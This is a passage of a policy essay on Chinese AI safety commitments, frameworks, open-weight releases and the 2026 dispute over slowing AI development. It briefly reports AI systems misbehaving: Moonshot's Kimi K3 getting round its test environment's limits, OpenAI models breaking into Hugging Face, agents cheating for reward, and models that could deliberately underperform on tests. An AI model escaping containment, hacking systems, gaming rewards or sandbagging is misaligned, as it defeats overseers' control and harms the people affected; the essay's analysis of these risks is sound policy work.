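In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to decide in advance which risks it would find intolerable. A company might decide, for example, that none of its models should be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model reached such a threshold, the company would continue developing or deploying it only after reducing the risk to below the threshold. If no precaution could do that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

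This agreement lets companies set their own thresholds and withhold commercially sensitive details. Publication at least lets outsiders check whether a company has done what it said.

Zhipu did not publish a framework. MiniMax and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments later, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that neither had published one. In all, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework. The eight presumably include the three Chinese companies, in which case five of the other 17 also broke the promise.

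Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. He thinks these companies' absence from the original list did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

### The December 2024 commitments

The domestic pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. The signatories were Alibaba, its financial affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud company, DeepSeek, Huawei, iFlytek, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security firm 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Moonshot was the most notable company that did not sign.

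The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses, on safety teams, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research. Much of this matches the Seoul commitments, but the two texts differ on what a company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with examples and a way to tell whether a model has crossed them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which companies define |
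| Crossing a limit | No further development or deployment unless the company can reduce the risk | No stated consequence |
| Testing | Before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Expert attempts to make the model misbehave, before each release or update |
| Publication | A safety framework by the next summit | Safety measures, capabilities and limitations, with no deadline |
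| Open release | No specific clause | "Appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" |

A Chinese signatory that finds its model helps people make weapons could therefore record the result, take some precautions and still release the model without clearly breaking the pledge. Zhipu had agreed at Seoul not to release such a model if the precautions were not good enough.

Singer suggests that the Chinese text has no red lines because the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and firm limits might have looked like overregulation. That is plausible, though the companies also had their own reasons to avoid a promise that could force them to give up a product.

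The December pledge was still a change from what Chinese industry bodies had been doing. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Concordia AI report from spring 2024, found that these bodies' safety projects were mostly about content and data security. Two of the pledge's six clauses cover data and infrastructure, but it also commits companies to research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

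A vague pledge may also have more effect in China than elsewhere, because officials sometimes turn industry proposals into rules. Singer notes that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations became a basis for the regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance's secretariat is at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry institute that tests models.

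In July 2025, CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions presented an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference. It adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. Five more companies signed, and CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new text calls for more assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", a phrase that could include weapons research but does not have to.

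### What the companies have published

Few Chinese companies have shown how they acted on these pledges. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek's unpublished tests reportedly covered self-replication and hacking ability.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C-plus. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, each received a D-minus. DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. None of the three Chinese companies had a published safety framework, and all three received an F for their preparations against existential risk, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

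The index partly measures openness, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. DeepSeek's F is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of carelessness. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence and probably chose fairly strict reviewers. But one of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, so Chinese companies were not graded only by foreigners.

The reviewers mainly criticized the Chinese companies for "complete passivity" in leaving protection from highly advanced AI to the government. Chinese regulators test chatbots before launch and can keep them off the market, a power that few foreign regulators have, and Zhipu or Alibaba could cite this in their defense. But the tests mostly cover content and ordinary security. They don't require a company to find out whether its model can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon, so a company that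 does only what regulators ask can overlook those dangers completely.

American companies have also retreated from some of their own promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying it could not solve a collective problem alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. American companies still publish more than their Chinese competitors, but a published framework is less useful if the company removes the strictest part when it becomes hard to keep.

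State-backed testers have filled part of the gap in China. In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated one a controllable risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. One concern was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code. CAICT did not name the models behind most of its results, so the tests helped show a problem existed but put little public pressure on any company to fix it.

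In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports. Its earlier tests covered content, resistance to attack and safety in ordinary applications. The new categories are much closer to the risks Chinese scientists had been warning about.

Concordia AI publishes a risk index by model family that combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a very capable model can still score low. Over one year, the highest score rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biological risk and 31 per cent for hacking, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early, but their hacking scores later fell, which suggests that Chinese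 developers can strengthen safeguards.

The newer results are worse. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safeguards against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. By October it had also covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat to earn a reward in training, and Moonshot's efforts to limit the use of its models for hacking. So a company without a published framework, such as DeepSeek, may still be working on safety.

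### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow and red lines

China's most detailed attempt to supply the missing thresholds came from a laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which draws on Zhou Bowen's idea that safety should advance as fast as capability. It uses two kinds of limit:

- A yellow line is an early warning. A developer whose model approaches one should add protections and oversight before continuing.
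- A red line marks an unacceptable risk. Crossing it can lead to restrictions on releasing the model or developing it further.

The framework covers dangers including hacking, biological threats and loss of control. Developers are supposed to predict a model's abilities before training, test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards. The framework is much closer to Zhipu's promise at Seoul than to the December pledge, because a bad test result has a consequence.

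The lines are still hard to apply. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A good textbook lowers those barriers slightly, so somebody has to decide how much help is too much. The framework pairs this line with tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. Exam results may be a poor guide to how much a model would help, since it could score well and be of little use in a laboratory, or score badly and still help with one crucial step.

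The laboratory also tested recent Chinese and foreign models in July 2025. None crossed a red line, but most fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models also fell in it for deception. The results are reassuring only about models from mid-2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

No company has to follow the framework. To make it harder to ignore, Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators refuse to register a model unless its developer has published a safety policy and tested for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai tests could serve this purpose. Developers already submit documents and test results before offering a model to the public, so regulators would only have to add to the list. A February 2024 draft of the testing standard had mentioned self-replication and biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues admit that tests can miss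 dangers nobody has thought of, and that companies testing themselves may report too little.

### Superintelligence, AGI and "self-evolution"

The same companies have been much more definite about what they want to build. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. He described AI that first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu also had a commercial reason to predict this, because Alibaba sells the computing power such systems would need.

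Wu presented the last stage mainly as an opportunity, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues had described it in 2021 as the point at which people could lose control. Alibaba had signed the December pledge nine months before Wu spoke, and nothing in the pledge conflicts with his goal.

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told potential investors in May 2026 that AGI mattered more to him than maximising profit. He also said the company would probably keep its most advanced models open and that computing power was its main constraint, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed that the leaked transcript of the meeting is authentic.

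Liang repeatedly spoke of "restraint", by which he meant low profit margins, affordable prices and open models, as Feng (2026) explains in *Low profile, high AI ambition*. This is restraint in making money from AI rather than caution about powerful AI, and cheap open models are likely to spread faster. Liang has shown some concern about how AI behaves. Thorbecke reports that he co-authored a DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

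Chinese developers have also begun to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, often calling it "self-evolution". Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's AI model development, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that it would be the biggest trend of the next year. She said developers could already see "an implementable and actionable path" to it, as quoted in Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). By November, Zhipu was aiming for a "fully self-training" model. Zilan Qian, a researcher cited by Thorbecke, thinks many Westerners underestimate China's progress, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms.

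The December pledge is poorly suited to companies using AI models to design new ones. Its testing clause applies before a release or an update, but a company can use a model this way long before releasing it or its successor. The pledge also covers risk management throughout development, so a careful company would check such a model anyway. The Seoul text is clearer because under it companies should also consider assessing risks during training.

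Controlling agents is already a practical problem. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment. Thorbecke attributes the finding to the US-based Frontier Security, but other reports attribute it to British testers.

### The case for open weights

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify them. At least seven Chinese developers release highly capable systems this way, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats them as a threat to national security. Chinese companies argue that openness can make people safer, and Zhipu made the best case for this in August 2026.

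Zhipu trained its new model, GLM-5.3, to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on a test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. Zhipu said its models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, including over 1,000 serious ones, some of them in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

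Zhipu argued that an open world "must also have an open shield". It reasoned that attackers will get powerful tools somehow, so defenders need them too, including volunteers who maintain free software and could never get special access to a closed American model. The company offered to scan the volunteers' code for bugs.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation, but safeguards in American models blocked its requests. It used the earlier GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The developer of a closed model decides which requests are legitimate, and rules that stop attackers can also stop their victims, who can use an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

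Open models also ease some worries about privacy. The China technology specialist Samm Sacks argued in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that privacy depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. An American company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines does not have to send its data to China. But whoever runs the server can also remove the model's safeguards.

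### The case against

Zhipu acknowledged that once it published GLM-5.3's weights, it could not control how people changed or used the model. The American standards agency, NIST, tested GLM-5.2 and found that it may be more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust (NIST, 2026). Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, reported that research from May 2026 showed that such safeguards are quick and easy to remove.

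A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues list suspending access to a dangerous model among the ways to limit an AI emergency. Moonshot or Zhipu could do this on its own servers, but neither the companies nor regulators could do it on the computers of everyone who had downloaded a copy. A mistake in releasing a closed model is therefore much easier to correct.

The defensive benefit depends on people repairing flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Zhipu delayed the weights by two weeks and first gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. The delay was a real precaution for a company in a very competitive market. But software maintainers have to write repairs and millions of users have to install them, which often takes longer than two weeks. By signing the Seoul commitments, Zhipu had agreed to explain why two weeks was enough and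 what result would have made it withhold the weights altogether, but it had no published threshold to show either.

Neither side's argument holds for every AI capability. The shield argument is fairly strong for hacking, because software can be repaired, so a model that finds flaws can help defenders at least as much as attackers. It is very weak for biological weapons, because a dangerous virus designed with a model's help can't be countered as quickly. Vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software updates.

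Companies choose openness for reasons besides safety. Technical staff at Moonshot told a visitor in May 2026 that the research team preferred open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Free models also bring little-known companies publicity. A company might well change its policy if selling access became more profitable.

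Beijing has so far tolerated the open release of AI models. Graham Webster concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open-weight models* that officials thought it safe enough to let anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and he notes that such models have put Chinese technology into daily use around the world. But officials have had doubts for some time. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a Chinese plan for safety standards reflected growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

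In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. Draft export controls followed, though Concordia AI judged in October that they would not end open-weight releases. Controls on foreign access could protect Chinese technology from competitors, but they would do little to prevent misuse inside China unless they also covered domestic downloads.

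## The dispute over slowing AI down, autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was "acting responsibly". He accused both companies of racing to build superhuman systems without proper safeguards. The same day the American news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, though they did not call the danger imminent. Global Times reported the story to Chinese readers, and *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates part of its article.

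Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that the leading laboratories had to improve their models more slowly, and that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. He wanted a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on the output of a rival's model. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within days.

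Amodei therefore proposed slowing AI down everywhere and holding China back in the meantime. Most official Chinese replies addressed the second proposal.

### A "Cold War playbook"

On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security, so he may well have been referring to fear of China rather than fear of AI. Many reports took his answer as a dismissal of the slowdown, but it is weak evidence that the ministry considers advanced AI safe.

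Global Times was more explicit, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, though its editorial writers conceded that it might look like a rational statement about safety, The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). According to Sheehan and Zhuang's summary, the editorial writers thought American companies would use export controls to hold Chinese competitors back, then use their lead to write global safety rules without China.

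A slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up, so preserving the American lead would depend on chip controls. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year. They make six months' progress while Chinese companies make twelve, and the lead is gone. If chip controls also halve the Chinese pace, the Americans are still six months ahead. Amodei wrote openly that America could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. The plan is coherent for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but Beijing would have to accept second place.

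Sheehan and Zhuang have some evidence that the remarks about China provoked the reaction. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media covered those statements, but no official answered them. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay attracted far more attention and appeared less than two weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington.

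Anthropic already had a poor reputation in China. In May it had published a policy paper urging Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed".

### Who would profit

The analysts whom Global Times interviewed focused on money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares worth $100 billion, at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that the company could now present any weakness in its revenue growth as responsible leadership. The newspaper added that Anthropic had signed large contracts for computing power, including one with Amazon for more than $100 billion over ten years. These contracts seem inconsistent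 with a call to slow down, though a company also needs computing power to run the models it already sells.

Liu Dian of Fudan University argued more convincingly that safety rules can favour the companies already in front, even when they apply equally to everyone. An audit that costs $20 million would take 0.02 per cent of the $100 billion Anthropic hoped to raise, but 10 per cent of the budget of a start-up with $200 million. This is a problem for small Chinese developers, but much less of one for Alibaba or Huawei.

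Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, noted that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, these models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the site, more than American models did.

A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this settles whether AI could escape control. Coxon's resignation is harder to explain as salesmanship, since he gave up his job. Anthropic's motives also drew suspicion outside China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests.

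Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported that some Chinese experts believed Americans for and against a slowdown were both trying to contain China. This stretches the argument too far, because if supporting a pause and opposing one both count as evidence of containment, no American position could count against the theory.

President Trump had rejected a slowdown too, so Amodei was not speaking for the US government. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, gave a reason Chinese readers might still take a company's essay as seriously as a government paper. He said that once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

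### "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"

Many Chinese officials and policy advisers judge proposals like Amodei's by an older slogan, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. They reason that a country with backward technology depends on foreign suppliers, cannot defend itself and cannot keep its people employed. They therefore see restraint as a risk itself, and expect anyone proposing it to show that it avoids a greater danger than falling behind.

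Much of the slogan's force comes from China's history. The country industrialised late, and in the century after the first Opium War began in 1839, foreign powers repeatedly defeated it and occupied parts of it. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects this history with American commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A reader who learned about the opium trade at school would not hear an American company's request to slow down as neutral.

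The slogan's word for security, *anquan*, can also mean safety, but the slogan is far more convincing when the word means security. A country without its own advanced AI may well be vulnerable to countries that have it. If *anquan* means safety, the slogan is almost backwards, because nobody can lose control of a model that doesn't exist. A speaker who switches between the two meanings can come to believe that faster development is the cautious choice.

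But holding back would not protect China from other countries' models. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. If Chen is right, China needs capable AI to defend itself, and a pause that left Mythos in American hands would not reassure him.

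The slogan's influence on policy varies. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending partly on how advanced the leaders believe Chinese technology is and how well the economy is doing. When they believe China is behind, they tend to favor growth. This suggests a difficulty for Amodei, who wanted to widen the American lead and later bring China under similar limits. Chinese leaders would probably be less willing to accept those limits if they believed China was further behind.

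Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). His wording leaves open how Beijing would respond to a pause it had helped design.

### Eric Xu: faster, in order to feel the risk

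On 17 September a journalist at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow AI down. Huawei published the exchange on 5 October, and the technology site IT之家 (2026) reported it in detail.

Xu said that most Chinese models are open, so their progress is fairly transparent, while American companies have more computing power and perhaps only they know how complex their models have become. He thought people in the Chinese market might therefore feel the risks less. He said Chinese developers needed to speed up until they reached a level at which they could feel the risks, and might then come to share the Americans' view. He added that he had always believed in balancing development against managing risk.

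That is much more careful than "speed up", the part Stan (2026) put in the headline of *'Speed up their pace'*. Xu said that he and his Chinese colleagues were not in a position to judge the American warnings, but he did not call them false. An Oxford researcher whom Stan consulted agreed that they were not in a position to judge.

The premise has some merit, because some dangers appear only in capable models. For example, a model has to recognise that it is being tested before it can deliberately do badly in the test. Anthropic itself has long defended building frontier models partly by arguing that safety researchers need them. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of its test environment a month before Xu spoke, so Chinese developers could already study at least one of the behaviours that worried the Americans. Thorbecke adds that Chinese companies have put far more resources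 into agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face.

Xu's conclusion is much less well supported than his premise. Chinese developers could learn about a danger from American test results, or by testing models jointly with foreigners, without first building something equally dangerous. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to "piggyback" on American work on alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend) and security. But the faster they close the gap, the less time American laboratories have to solve these problems first, so Chinese laboratories may have less of that work to use.

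Huawei also has a stake in the dispute, because it makes Ascend, a leading Chinese line of AI chips. Xu said at the same conference that Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet demand in China, the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026) reported. He therefore had little need to seek more orders that week, but Huawei is expanding its chip production and would lose a great deal from a long pause.

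Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip maker Nvidia, went further than Xu and told a conference that month that nobody in China talks about AI doomsday. This is wrong, since Andrew Yao had warned an audience in Shanghai two years earlier that people could be "eliminated".

### The DeepSeek engineer and the atomic bomb

The most widely read reply from inside a Chinese AI company came from Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek who writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips carry out a model's calculations efficiently. In a blog post dated 13 September, he predicted that AI would write kernels as well as he could within six months or a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) includes a translation of the post.

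Liu Shengyu thought society might move towards one of two extremes. One was communism, in which AI would make everyone much better off. He stopped describing it partway through, saying he was worried about the censors. The other was the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few technology companies hold most of the resources and nearly everyone else has only weak AI. He wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it that way.

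He singled out Anthropic, comparing its control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted that this was somewhat exaggerated. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). On 15 September he wrote that he had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the post was only his personal view. The post is not evidence of DeepSeek's position, but it shows that at least one engineer there saw the concentration of power as the greater danger.

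Liu Shengyu said he kept working because, even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of a model, other companies would carry on and AI would still end his career. He therefore had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American developers give the same reason for not stopping on their own. In such a situation, each person would prefer everyone to slow down but gains nothing by doing so alone, and the usual remedy is an agreement that binds everybody. Amodei wanted to solve this problem, but Liu distrusted him too much to want his solution.

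His own remedy, cheap open models, would weaken a monopoly but do nothing to stop a model from escaping control. Someone who fears Anthropic's power more than runaway machines can reasonably accept that, but someone who shares Coxon's fears could not.

### Zhang Hongjiang: testing before capability

Zhang Hongjiang came much closer to the American warnings. He founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018, signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and is now a partner in a venture capital firm. In Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, published on 29 September, he said that developers should immediately put more energy and money into testing whether models are reliable and secure, "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities".

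This is a partial slowdown, although he did not call it one. If a company with 90 researchers on capability and 10 on testing moved 30 people from capability to testing, it would have four times as many testers and a third fewer people making the model stronger. This may be easier to accept than a pause because nobody has to stop and no country is singled out for restrictions.

The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face alarmed Zhang Hongjiang. He was less concerned by the harm than by the fact that nobody had designed the model with malicious intent, and that it could plan its own behaviour without realising the risks. Like the *Qiushi* commentator in July, he described a danger that does not require AI to be hostile or conscious.

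He then compared AI with nuclear power, where he said most research money now goes into safety, to prevent another Chernobyl. He thought AI would be harder to control because satellites and seismic sensors can detect nuclear sites and tests, while AI models are software and leave few such traces. States also carry out most nuclear tests, whereas companies all over the world build AI and put commercial success first. He did not expect any country or company to restrain itself, so he called for supervision across borders.

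He accepted that if one country paused, another might catch up, but argued that "national interests must yield" when human survival is at risk. This reverses the slogan about development, since he treats falling behind as the smaller danger. He was speaking at an international forum in Singapore, where such a view is easy to express. But as a venture capitalist, he has no obvious commercial reason to ask for less work on capability.

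### Hong Kong, December 2026

The argument resumed on 30 November, when Amodei and Altman each published another essay. Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities, and an American safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to protect its model weights and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports these details. The delay partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic's actions did not match its words, though six weeks of repairs is a modest slowdown.

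Two days later several senior Chinese advisers discussed the subject at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who opposed restricting AI "simply because of one concern or another". He made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

That exception is broader than it looks, because it would clearly cover the kind of machine Gao and his co-authors had warned about in 2021, one that devises the rules of its own development. It might also cover some of the self-improving systems whose progress Amodei wanted to limit. Gao and Amodei may agree that the most dangerous systems need limits and disagree about how many systems are that dangerous, although headlines presented Gao as rejecting the American proposal outright.

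Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, raised a problem for Gao's rule by warning that even the most advanced developers might not foresee that a model was about to go beyond its limits. If so, regulators who restrict only the models that can exceed their design would often identify those models only after they had done so. To leave a margin of safety, regulators would have to restrict some models that later turn out to be harmless.

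Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests, according to Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He took civil aviation as his model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation, and he called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

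Aviation supports the case for caution more than Gong seemed to intend. A new aircraft model needs regulators' approval before it carries passengers, however strong the demand, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after an accident. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before the United States did. Amodei's waiting period is closer to this system than letting the market set the pace would be. Liu Shengyu felt that market forces were driving him into an arms race.

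### What a fairer pause would settle

Imagining a different proposal can help separate the disputes about facts from the disputes about who gains. If the proposal had no export controls, slowed American and Chinese companies equally, and gave China a full part in writing the rules, most of Global Times's objections would disappear. Liu Dian's worry about costs would remain for small companies, but governments could address it by paying for audits. Liu Shengyu would be only partly satisfied, because an equal slowdown could leave Anthropic in the lead.

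Xu and Gao would still have reasons to object to an equal slowdown. It would delay Chinese developers in reaching the level at which Xu expects them to feel the risks, and Gao opposes broad restrictions whoever proposes them. The two men disagree with Amodei mainly about how near the danger is and whether people would recognise it in time, and better terms for China would not resolve that disagreement.

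There is also a factual disagreement about how AGI would arrive. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect it to come gradually, through robots and experience of the physical world, whereas Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven by software alone. People who expect gradual progress have less reason to slow development early. Qian suspects that each side expects the path that favors its own strengths, since China has many robot makers but too few advanced chips.

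The two sides largely agree that machines have begun to help build their successors, but they disagree about how fast and how far this will go. The Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, and the government-guided framework of September had described it as a present trend. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports.

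Another factual question is whether the leader in AI would gain a decisive advantage. China Daily attacked the American view of AI competition as an "existential, winner-take-all contest". Sheehan told Thompson that he too doubts a country could use superintelligence to permanently subjugate its rivals, and that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. If he is right, Amodei has less reason to insist on the controls that offended Beijing, and Chinese commentators have less reason to treat a temporary lag as a disaster. The slogan about development would then also be somewhat less persuasive.

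In practice, people rarely answer the two kinds of question separately. Those who think a catastrophe is unlikely will naturally look for another reason why a rich company wants its competitors to slow down, while those who think it likely will accept unfair terms, as Zhang Hongjiang was prepared to do. The Chinese experts cited in Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) accepted that no winner of the race could escape the risks of AI, but they spent much of the article on American anxiety about China.

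Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that most of the wider Chinese technology and policy community is sceptical of a slowdown but does not reject it. Some doubt Amodei's motives, and others doubt that the plan would work. The second group has a strong case as long as nobody can reliably check whether a foreign company has slowed down. Zhang Hongjiang raised this difficulty when he compared software with nuclear tests.

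## What the cases share, and how Chinese and Western framings compare

The divide between Chinese and Western views is much less clear over the whole period since 2015 than it was in the autumn of 2026, when the best-known calls to slow AI down came from Americans and most of the prominent objections came from China. The table below arranges the eight cases by risk. Its Western column gives the views of the people who have dominated each debate, such as Musk, Hinton and Amodei, though many of their colleagues disagree with them.

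| Risk | Usual Chinese framing | Usual Western framing | Main exception in China | Main exception in the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, 2015–17 | Far off or impossible, and dangerous mainly if conscious | A capable machine with the wrong goals could cause disaster | Huang Tiejun expected machines to overtake people | Ray Kurzweil looked forward to it |
| Lost jobs | A threat to social stability; keep people in work | A threat to incomes and equality; share the gains | Kai-Fu Lee stressed inequality and proposed a stipend | Elon Musk thought AI would make jobs pointless |
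| Lost privacy | Companies misuse data, and the state should restrain them | Companies and governments both threaten it | Lao Dongyan feared the state more than companies | Scott McNealy of Sun Microsystems said in 1999 that people had no privacy and should get over it |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban a narrow class of them | Researchers and campaigners want broad limits | Zhou Zhihua joined a boycott | The US government opposes a treaty |
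| Loss of control over AGI | A hard problem that better design can manage | A problem that nobody yet knows how to solve | Zhang Bo thinks control can never be complete | François Chollet doubts that AI can improve itself explosively |
| Catastrophe, in joint statements | A shared danger for governments to manage together | A risk of human extinction | Andrew Yao warned that people could be "eliminated" | Yann LeCun thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines |
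| Unsafe models | The state sets the rules, and open models help defenders | Companies set and publish their own limits | Zhipu promised at Seoul to withhold dangerous models | xAI and Mistral received the same failing grade as DeepSeek |
| Speed of development | Falling behind is the greater danger | Leading companies should slow down together | Zhang Hongjiang would put testing before capability | David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture" |

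The exceptions differ greatly in weight. Zhou Zhihua was one name on a list, whereas the US government can block a treaty.

### Common assumptions among the Chinese speakers

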